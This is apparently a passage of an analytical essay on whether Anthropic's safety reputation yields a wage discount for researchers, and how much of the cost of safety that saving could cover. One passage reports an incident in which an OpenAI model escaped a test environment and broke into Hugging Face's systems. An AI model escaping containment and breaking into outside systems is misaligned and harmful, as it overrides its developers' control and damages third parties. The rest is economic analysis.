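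The refusal also concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons. A researcher who mainly fears losing control of a superhuman system can learn from it that Anthropic will lose money for a principle, but not whether it would slow down with a rival about to overtake it. On that question, she also has to consider that Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training under certain conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that are hard to see from outside. If he is right, even an attentive recruit will find it difficult to judge the company by its record.

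### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first and largest stage of training models, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and he told Mills that employees receive their first shares after six. If his grant was close to the company's average of about $850,000 a year, leaving cost him roughly $425,000 in shares he would have received two months later. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably received their shares already. Critics, like companies, are more believable when they give something up to act on their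 views, so Coxon's resignation deserves more weight than theirs. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too.

His complaint was about what he expected to happen. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought there was perhaps too much paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pressing ahead. Recruits could already see that pressure, so his resignation should change their view of Anthropic less than a report of misconduct would.

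He also judged the two companies' staff differently. Fortune (2026) reports his view that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the risks but are racing because they think no rival would be as responsible. Someone who fully agreed with him could still prefer Anthropic and accept less pay to work there.

But Coxon's criticism may do more damage than this comparison suggests. The most likely reason for a researcher to accept lower pay is that she doesn't want to take part in something reckless. If Coxon persuades her, she will no longer see joining Anthropic as a way to avoid that, even if she still thinks it is the best of the developers.

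Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Letting senior staff say this openly makes a company's reassurances easier to believe. But it is also strange for a recruit to hear this about a company she is thinking of joining because it is safe.

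### The split with safety advocates

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and Nolan reports that some prominent members of that community broke with the company as its listing approached. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks, said many researchers he knows believe Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision.

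Adler's acquaintances are not a random sample. But a researcher could share their view without thinking Anthropic is careless. If the first company to build a superhuman system is the most likely to cause a disaster, the leading company may be more dangerous than careless competitors who are behind, even if it is careful.

Others object to the plan itself. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful ones on their own. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

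People who worry more about AI therefore won't always accept less pay from Anthropic. Someone who is moderately worried may take a lower salary to work at the most careful developer, but someone who thinks nobody should build these systems won't work there at any salary. As models become more powerful, some of Anthropic's most committed staff may change their minds and leave the industry, as Coxon did. The company would then lose the people it had been counting on to accept less pay.

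### Enforcing the promise by leaving

Staff who joined for safety can leave if the company breaks its promises. That threat can help the company, because recruits will trust its promises more if breaking them would drive staff away.

Suppose skipping some safety tests would gain a developer $500 million, and each resignation costs it $2 million in recruitment and lost work. The developer would gain overall unless at least 250 people left in response. That is more than a quarter of a company of 950, roughly Anthropic's size in late 2024, but less than 5 per cent of a company of 5,300. But a larger company may also gain more from breaking its word. Anthropic's revenue has lately grown much faster than its staff costs. A broken promise that raised revenue by 1 per cent would have gained it about twice as much, relative to its staff costs, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first half.

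The threat to quit is weak when staff have nowhere better to go. If Anthropic's researchers believe that every rival is worse, they will stay as long as the company remains a little more careful than OpenAI. This doesn't hold Anthropic to a fixed standard, so if OpenAI became more careless, Anthropic could too without losing anyone. Coxon responded by leaving the industry altogether, which few people will do.

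Leaving one at a time can also make things worse, because the most worried people tend to go first and those who remain are less likely to object to the next broken promise. A joint threat to quit avoids this, as OpenAI's staff showed when they forced the return of Sam Altman, but people need to know what their employer is doing before they can make one. Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic in 2022 and has since left, describes the company in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) as now "a massive organization with many silos and secrets".

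Staff who own shares may also side with the founders against the company's trust when safety is expensive. To dissolve the trust, all seven founders would have to agree and win a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

The threat to leave may weaken further as AI improves. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A resignation hurts the company less as the models do more of that work. A developer that could replace its researchers with its own models would also save little by paying those researchers less.

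### When rivals copy the practice

Amodei uses recruits' preferences to put pressure on other developers. When someone joins because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes him saying at a 2024 conference that after about five such refusals the other company "gets really sick of it" and before long has a team doing the same thing.

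If this persuades rivals to become as careful as Anthropic, it eliminates Anthropic's wage discount. Suppose a researcher would give up $300,000 a year to work at a careful developer instead of its rival. If the rival closes half the gap in safety, she might give up only $150,000, and if it closes the whole gap, she would give up nothing. A chief executive who cared only about hiring researchers cheaply would tell recruits to keep their reasons for joining to themselves. Amodei's request that they share those reasons is therefore some evidence that he cares more about safety than about the discount, although it also advertises the company and puts pressure on competitors.

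When rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, Anthropic no longer saves on wages, but this loss is partly offset because the practices stop putting it at a disadvantage. If every developer spends the same share of its chips on testing, none falls behind by doing so. This is the best outcome for safety that the hiring advantage could produce, because it makes other companies more careful too.

Anthropic does badly if rivals copy only part of its approach. Job candidates can only tell a rival about practices they have heard of, so rivals are likely to copy a published safety policy sooner than a decision to set aside thousands of chips for testing. A rival could publish a similar policy, win over researchers who can't see the difference, and keep using its chips to train better models. Anthropic would then lose its discount on researchers' pay and still bear most of the cost.

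Another problem Mowshowitz raises is that candidates may praise a practice to convince Anthropic that they fit its culture. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good, and a rival misled in this way could still end up adopting a safety practice. But it might drop the practice after finding that hiring was no easier.

Candidates may also join for reasons that a rival can't easily copy. Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI when one of Anthropic's founders told him that serious people in Washington trusted the founder and regularly consulted him. Vendrov now thinks that was when he decided to join Anthropic. He was attracted by influence over how AI develops, so OpenAI could not have won him over by copying a testing procedure.

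### Whether rivals have changed

In July 2026, employees of several developers asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow frontier AI deliberately. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as did Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, Altman told a conference that the moment called for "more caution, not less caution".

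OpenAI gave up very little by making these statements. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI later announced that it had taken a step similar to Anthropic's training delay. This is better evidence of a change, because a delay uses up time in a close race.

The other rivals have moved less, or in the opposite direction. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. But Google lifted its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. On the day Huxiu's report appeared, Mark Zuckerberg argued that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement.

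OpenAI's change may have little to do with recruiting. Huxiu traces the July statement to an incident the week before, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt viscerally. Such an incident could make a company more careful even if it had never lost a recruit to Anthropic. Amodei bases his claim that rivals respond to refusals on his own experience, and he doesn't name the practice they copied, calling it only "X".

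Whatever the cause, researchers choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI now have less reason to think the two differ greatly in their concern about the pace of AI. If OpenAI continues to do what it says, Anthropic's advantage over its closest competitor will shrink, and OpenAI will have less need to pay extra to people who worry about safety.

### How many researchers would accept less

In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5 per cent, and the average was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

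Such answers depend heavily on who is answering. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the danger at 50.5 per cent on average. These people had chosen to attend, and they were far more worried than the researchers in the survey. Anthropic's staff presumably selected themselves in a similar way, so their opinions are a poor guide to those of the people it has yet to hire.

The share of researchers who would accept lower pay for a safer employer is probably well below 38 per cent. Some of those who see a serious danger won't work at any frontier developer, and others think the developers are all equally dangerous. Many would be glad for Anthropic to be careful but see no reason to accept lower pay for it. But the survey is three years old, and AI has advanced so much since then that people who dismissed the risk may have changed their minds.

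The July statement provides another rough measure. A first-day copy of the list of signatories, posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list later grew to 1,324 names, according to the blogger Simon Willison. The first-day signatories from Anthropic were about 10 per cent of its 5,300 staff, or about 20 per cent of its technical staff if half the staff are technical and only they signed. Those from OpenAI were at least 3 per cent of all its staff. Signing required no sacrifice, particularly at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too, so some signatories would surely refuse a pay cut. Other employees would accept one but never saw the list.

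It seems reasonable to guess that a fifth of qualified people would give up a noticeable part of their pay, but the share could easily be a tenth or two-fifths.

### What growth does to the marginal hire

Anthropic's workforce has grown more than fivefold since late 2024. The table compares its need for technical staff with the number of people who might accept less pay to work there. The calculation assumes that half of Anthropic's employees were technical at both dates and that the company recruits from the 20,900 researchers and engineers in Zeki's data.

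| Share who would accept less pay for safety | Number of such people | Share of them Anthropic needed in late 2024 | Share it needs now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,090 | 23% | More than all of them |
| 20% | 4,180 | 11% | 63% |
| 40% | 8,360 | 6% | 32% |

In late 2024 Anthropic could have filled every technical post with people who cared about safety, even on the most pessimistic assumption. Now, if a fifth of researchers would accept less pay, Anthropic would need almost two-thirds of that group to fill its technical posts, including many who like their present colleagues or think they can do more good by improving a less careful company from within. If it kept growing at its recent rate, it would need the whole group in about six months.

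Anthropic also hires from universities and ordinary software companies, so the number of qualified people isn't fixed. Recruits from those places may accept less than OpenAI pays because they have no offer from OpenAI. In that case, Anthropic would save money, but not because of its reputation for safety.

Similarly, Anthropic already employs nearly half of the signatories on the July list. If it hired every signatory from OpenAI, Google and Meta, it would gain 583 people, about six weeks' growth at its recent rate, and would then have to recruit elsewhere.

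The last person Anthropic hires for most technical jobs is therefore probably someone who wouldn't accept less pay for the sake of safety. Because the company pays the same salary to everyone at a given level, that person's outside offers also set the wage for colleagues who would have accepted less. A separate pay scale for alignment research might let the company pay less for that work, because almost everyone who applies for it cares about safety. But paying safety researchers less than other engineers would make the company's commitment to safety less convincing.

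Growth can also make the company less attractive to the people who do care about safety. Three former employees and two others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A researcher who joined partly to work with people who share her concerns loses some of that benefit whenever the company hires someone indifferent to them. The founders also have less time for each recruit. When Vendrov was a junior candidate, one of them took him aside to talk about how to make AI go well. If Anthropic kept growing at 150 per cent a year, it would add almost 8,000 people in the next twelve months, or more than 20 a day.

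Amodei argues that the leading company has the most power to move other companies towards better practices, so someone who wants to influence the whole industry may prefer a large careful developer to a small one. This should appeal more to senior researchers, who can expect to affect what the company does, than to one engineer among thousands, who has less reason to expect that.

Committed researchers are harder to poach than their colleagues even on full pay, so a company can lose the wage discount and still keep their loyalty. If a fifth of Anthropic's staff are this committed, that is about 1,060 people, more than the whole company employed in late 2024.

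## How much of the cost of safety the saving could cover

Anthropic may now get little or no wage discount on most technical jobs, but how much a discount would save still matters. If even a generous discount saved little compared with the cost of being careful, the strong version of the argument would fail, however much researchers cared about safety.

Let W be what a developer spends on staff and d the wage discount. Without the discount, the same people would cost W/(1 − d), so the developer saves

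W/(1 − d) − W = W × d/(1 − d).

Anthropic's personnel cost was $4.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.24 billion. The table shows what three possible discounts would have saved it.

| Assumed discount | Saving over nine months | Share of revenue | Days of revenue | Days of margin, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.25 billion | 0.8% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | $0.53 billion | 1.6% | 4 | 9 |
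| 25% | $1.6 billion | 4.8% | 13 | 26 |

These discounts are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real discount. Five per cent is a little more than Swedish men gave up in pay to work for the best-rated company in their industry, 10 per cent is about what Brazilian job seekers' ratings implied, and 25 per cent is Stern's estimate for biologists who could publish.

The estimate is high because it applies the discount to everyone, including salespeople and lawyers. If only a fifth of the staff would accept 10 per cent less pay, the saving falls to about $0.11 billion. Anthropic couldn't save even that much while it pays everyone at the same level the same amount.

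The last column matters because a company that loses a sale also avoids the cost of serving the customer. The research group Epoch AI put Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, at 40 per cent in 2025. It has probably risen since. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue on computing, but that included research as well as serving customers. So 50 per cent seems a reasonable guess.

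The savings look larger compared with profit. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If its staff were already accepting 25 per cent less pay, the loss would have been twice as large without the discount.

### Keeping people

If Anthropic's reputation keeps its annual departure rate ten percentage points lower than it would otherwise be, the company has 530 fewer of its 5,300 staff to replace each year. If replacing someone costs a year's pay, about $1.28 million on average, the company saves $0.68 billion a year, or $0.51 billion over nine months. That is almost as much as a 10 per cent discount would save.

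Both assumptions could be well off. Anthropic's departure rate is about seven points lower than OpenAI's in one set of retention figures and 14 points lower in the other, and replacing someone might cost between half a year's pay and two years'. Those ranges give a gain of $0.24 billion to $1.9 billion a year. Rising shares and the company's momentum also explain part of the difference in retention. If safety explains a third of a ten-point difference, and replacement costs a year's pay, the gain is $0.23 billion a year.

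A year's pay may understate the cost of losing a senior researcher to a competitor, because she takes her knowledge of how the company trains its models. But it may greatly overstate the cost of losing someone who joined when the shares were cheap. In the earlier example, a recruit from the summer of 2025 receives shares each year that were worth $20.7 million at the offer price. If she leaves, Anthropic can cancel the shares she has not yet earned and give her successor new ones worth $850,000 a year. Other shareholders then gain nearly $20 million a year, unless her work was worth that much more than her successor's.

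Adding the full gain from retention to the full saving on pay would also overstate the benefit, because the more the company uses a researcher's preference for working there to pay her less, the less that preference helps to keep her.

### Better recruits

A careful developer might pay the going rate and get better researchers for it. Their quality could be worth more than any plausible saving on pay, because researchers decide how the company uses its chips, and the chips cost far more than the researchers do.

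A model by Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of the value. Tadepalli (2026) uses it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. In the model, progress in AI software is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, whether people or AI models do it, and C is the computing power available for research. If better recruits raise L by 10 per cent, progress speeds up by 5.4 per cent. To get the same improvement from chips alone, the company would need 12.4 per cent more of them, since 1.1 raised to the power 0.55/0.45 is 1.124.

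Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the nine months, according to the investment research firm Sacra. If half of that went to research, 12.4 per cent more would have cost about $1.2 billion, more than twice what a 10 per cent wage discount would save. (Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 put research at about 60 per cent of the company's computing costs, but its sales have grown enormously since.)

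The weak point is the assumption that a reputation for safety makes the whole research staff 10 per cent better. If it improves only a fifth of them by that much, the gain is about $0.23 billion. The evidence that more capable workers care more about an employer's conduct only weakly supports either figure. I would still expect a chief executive to care about this gain most, since even a small improvement in research is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

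### Safety staff and chips

A wage discount can cover much of the cost of safety staff. With a 10 per cent discount, a developer of any size could hire one extra safety researcher for every nine other employees and spend no more on wages than a rival that paid full wages and didn't make the extra hires.

Anthropic's known transfers of engineers to security and safety work are well within that limit. At the company's average cost per person, the 250 or so people involved cost about $320 million a year, while a 10 per cent discount on its current payroll would save roughly $760 million a year. The transfers may cost more than the engineers' pay, since Anthropic presumably expected their work on products to earn more than they were paid.

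Some safety research also becomes commercially useful, though this can take years. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company had funded interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, for about four years before it had any commercial value. If that team had 50 people, it would cost about $64 million a year at today's average cost per person.

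Safety research also needs chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how developers divide their computing power, and gave a snapshot of the company's own. Safety took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical and half of all computing went to research, safety research used about $0.56 billion of computing in nine months, slightly more than a 10 per cent discount would save. But only the part above what rivals spend counts towards the safety cost. If a rival used 2 per cent of its research computing for safety, Anthropic's extra cost would be $0.38 billion.

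Developers also run safeguards while customers use their models, such as a second model that checks conversations for attempts to build a weapon. How much computing these take depends on their design and how many conversations they check. If the other half of Anthropic's computing serves customers, each extra 1 per cent spent on safeguards costs $94 million over nine months, and an extra 5.7 per cent costs as much as a 10 per cent discount saves.

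### Delayed releases

A developer that delays a model goes on selling its old ones, so a saving of four days' revenue could cover a six-week delay if the developer loses few enough sales. The 10 per cent discount would pay for a 10 per cent fall in sales lasting about three months.

If all of Anthropic's growth came from new models, which is a pessimistic assumption, a six-week delay would set that growth back by six weeks. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47 per cent, revenue would be 16 per cent lower than without the delay. On quarterly revenue of $17 billion, the company would lose $2.7 billion in sales and about $1.4 billion in margin, more than two and a half times what the 10 per cent discount saved in nine months. The loss would continue until the company caught up.

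The true cost of the delay announced in November is probably lower, because customers keep finding new uses for existing models. OpenAI also took a similar step with its own next model, so fewer customers should have a better one to switch to.

Lost sales may not be the main cost of a delay, however, if a rival's short lead in AI research grows into a long one. Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. A delay that reduced that value by 1 per cent would cost shareholders $15 billion, about as much as a 10 per cent discount on the current payroll would save in 20 years. The share price showed no such loss when the company announced its delay, but the example shows that a lower wage bill can offset little of the loss if a company falls behind.

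Anthropic's first delay may have been its costliest. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. He said Anthropic arguably had a chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment", and that waiting had "real commercial consequences".

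ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Nobody can know how many of those users would have chosen Claude if it had come out first. Subscriptions brought Anthropic $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If that revenue would have been 15 per cent higher without the delay in releasing Claude, the lost margin cancels out a 10 per cent wage discount four years after the delay.

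But Amodei also said the delay set the company's culture. If it helped persuade researchers that Anthropic was serious about safety, part of the delay's cost was an investment in the reputation that now attracts them. That kind of investment can pay off for years, unless rivals earn the same reputation more cheaply.

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He put no figure on either, and he has reason to emphasise such sacrifices. But if he is even roughly right about the lead, savings on pay probably could not have covered the cost.

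### Refused business

At a profit margin of 50 per cent, a 10 per cent discount on pay would cover the profit lost by refusing about $1.1 billion of sales over nine months, or 3.2 per cent of revenue. That might be enough to make up for refusing one large contract, but probably not for a strict policy on who may use the models.

Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue over those nine months, according to Sacra. Cutting all of them off would have cost $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in sales and about half that in margin. Anthropic was still earning this money, so it has not yet borne that cost. Some of the violations may have nothing to do with safety, and rivals presumably turn away some of the same customers. Still, the estimate suggests that fully enforcing its own rules could cost Anthropic more than a 10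 per cent discount would save.

The cost of the Pentagon dispute is harder to estimate, partly because the courts have disagreed about it. Lost military contracts might be a small part of the damage. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, an average of about $1.7 billion each over nine months. If the dispute drove away one of them, Anthropic would lose about $0.8 billion in margin.

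### Comparing the two sides

The table combines these costs for a developer of Anthropic's size over the same nine months. The low column is for a developer slightly more careful than its rivals, and the high column is for one that is much more careful. All the percentages are guesses. As before, half of all computing goes to research.

| Safety cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safety and security staff (5% or 10% of personnel cost) | $0.24 billion | $0.48 billion |
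| Extra research computing for safety (2% or 6%) | $0.19 billion | $0.56 billion |
| Extra computing for safeguards (1% or 5%) | $0.09 billion | $0.47 billion |
| Delay (none, or six weeks' growth for one quarter) | None | $1.4 billion |
| Refused business (1% or 5% of revenue, at a 50% margin) | $0.17 billion | $0.83 billion |
| Total | $0.7 billion | $3.7 billion |

A 5 per cent discount would cover 37 per cent of the low total and 7 per cent of the high one. A 10 per cent discount would cover about three-quarters of the low total and a seventh of the high one. A 25 per cent discount would cover the low total nearly twice, but less than half of the high one.

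Counting better retention and better researchers as well as lower pay raises the developer's gain to about $2.2 billion, or 60 per cent of the high total for the cost of safety. This assumes a 10 per cent pay discount, a departure rate ten percentage points lower and researchers who are 10 per cent better. The estimate is too high because it counts some of the same preferences twice and attributes all of the improvement in retention to safety.

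The strong version of the argument could therefore be true of a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals. But researchers have less reason to accept lower pay for a slight difference, and may not notice it. A developer in the low column is unlikely to get as large a discount as one in the high column, so the most favourable combination in these figures is also one of the least plausible.

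Anthropic also spends money to attract people who want to do good. Its donation matching programme led to a non-cash charge of $2 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is more than a 25 per cent discount would have saved in nine months. The charge may not recur at that size, and employees who donate are not necessarily worried about AI. But if the match helps attract safety-minded researchers, the company may be paying more for their loyalty than it saves on their salaries.

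### Why the offset is shrinking

A given pay discount covers less of the cost of safety as a developer's revenue and other spending outgrow its payroll. This has happened very quickly at Anthropic. The 2025 row below uses Epoch AI's estimates, which combine staff costs with other expenses, so the personnel figure is an upper limit.

| Period | Revenue | Personnel cost | Computing cost | Computing per dollar of personnel | 10% discount as a share of revenue |
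|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | At most $2.9 billion | $6.8 billion | At least $2.30 | At most 7.2% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $3.1 billion | $8.9 billion | $2.90 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $9.9 billion | $5.80 | 1.1% |

In the third quarter, a 10 per cent discount on pay would have been worth about one day's revenue. The discount would now cover a smaller share of the costs of delay and refused business, which grow with revenue, and of the cost of setting aside chips, which grows with computing. It would still cover the same share of the cost of safety staff, because their pay grows with everyone else's.

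Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's computing costs have risen about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. Its workforce has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued and the cost per person stayed the same, spending on computing per dollar spent on personnel would rise by another 60 per cent each year.

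The saving would also be small compared with the company's spending commitments. In the twelve months after September 2026, it owes $69.8 billion under purchase agreements and leases, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, its staff would cost $6.8 billion over the same period. Even if the payroll were two and a half times as large, at $17 billion, a 10 per cent discount would save less than 3 per cent of that $69.8 billion.

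Ordinary business decisions can now easily outweigh a wage discount. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter, and told investors that this cost significantly more than long-term contracts. If the difference was only 12 per cent, long-term contracts would have saved as much in that quarter as a 10 per cent wage discount did in nine months. Nolan also reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

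Other developers spend heavily on chips too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its spending in 2025. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, staff made up 15 per cent of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 23 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half of that year, while computing made up well over half at both.

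### When models do the research

Automation could reduce the offset further by letting a developer do more research with fewer people. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic merges more than 80 per cent of its production code through Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. In the July snapshot, research by AI models used about 12 per cent of the company's research computing, twice as much as safety. Rijo found a warning in the amended prospectus that Anthropic may "imminently" reach what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

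Researchers disagree about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to test their ideas, and those chips cause some of the acceleration.

On either account, a developer gains less by paying its researchers a little below the going rate. If METR is right, models are replacing or multiplying human labour, and the payroll should become a smaller part of what research costs. If Tadepalli is right, progress depends heavily on chips, so a developer gives up more by setting them aside for safety.

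The value of better recruits is less certain. In Greenblatt's model, if AI does half the research labour and the human researchers are 10 per cent better, total labour rises by 5 per cent, and the gain falls from $1.2 billion to about $0.6 billion. If AI does nine-tenths of the labour, the gain falls to a little over $0.1 billion.

This assumes that people and models do separate parts of the work, which may be wrong. If people decide what the models should investigate, a better researcher makes everything under her direction more useful. Suppose 1,000 researchers, who would otherwise earn $2 million each, direct $35 billion of research computing a year. A 10 per cent wage discount would save the developer $200 million, but it would gain $350 million if better choices of experiments made the computing 1 per cent more productive. The developer would then have good reason to pay full wages and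 use its reputation to get the best people, at least until the models could choose experiments better than those people could.
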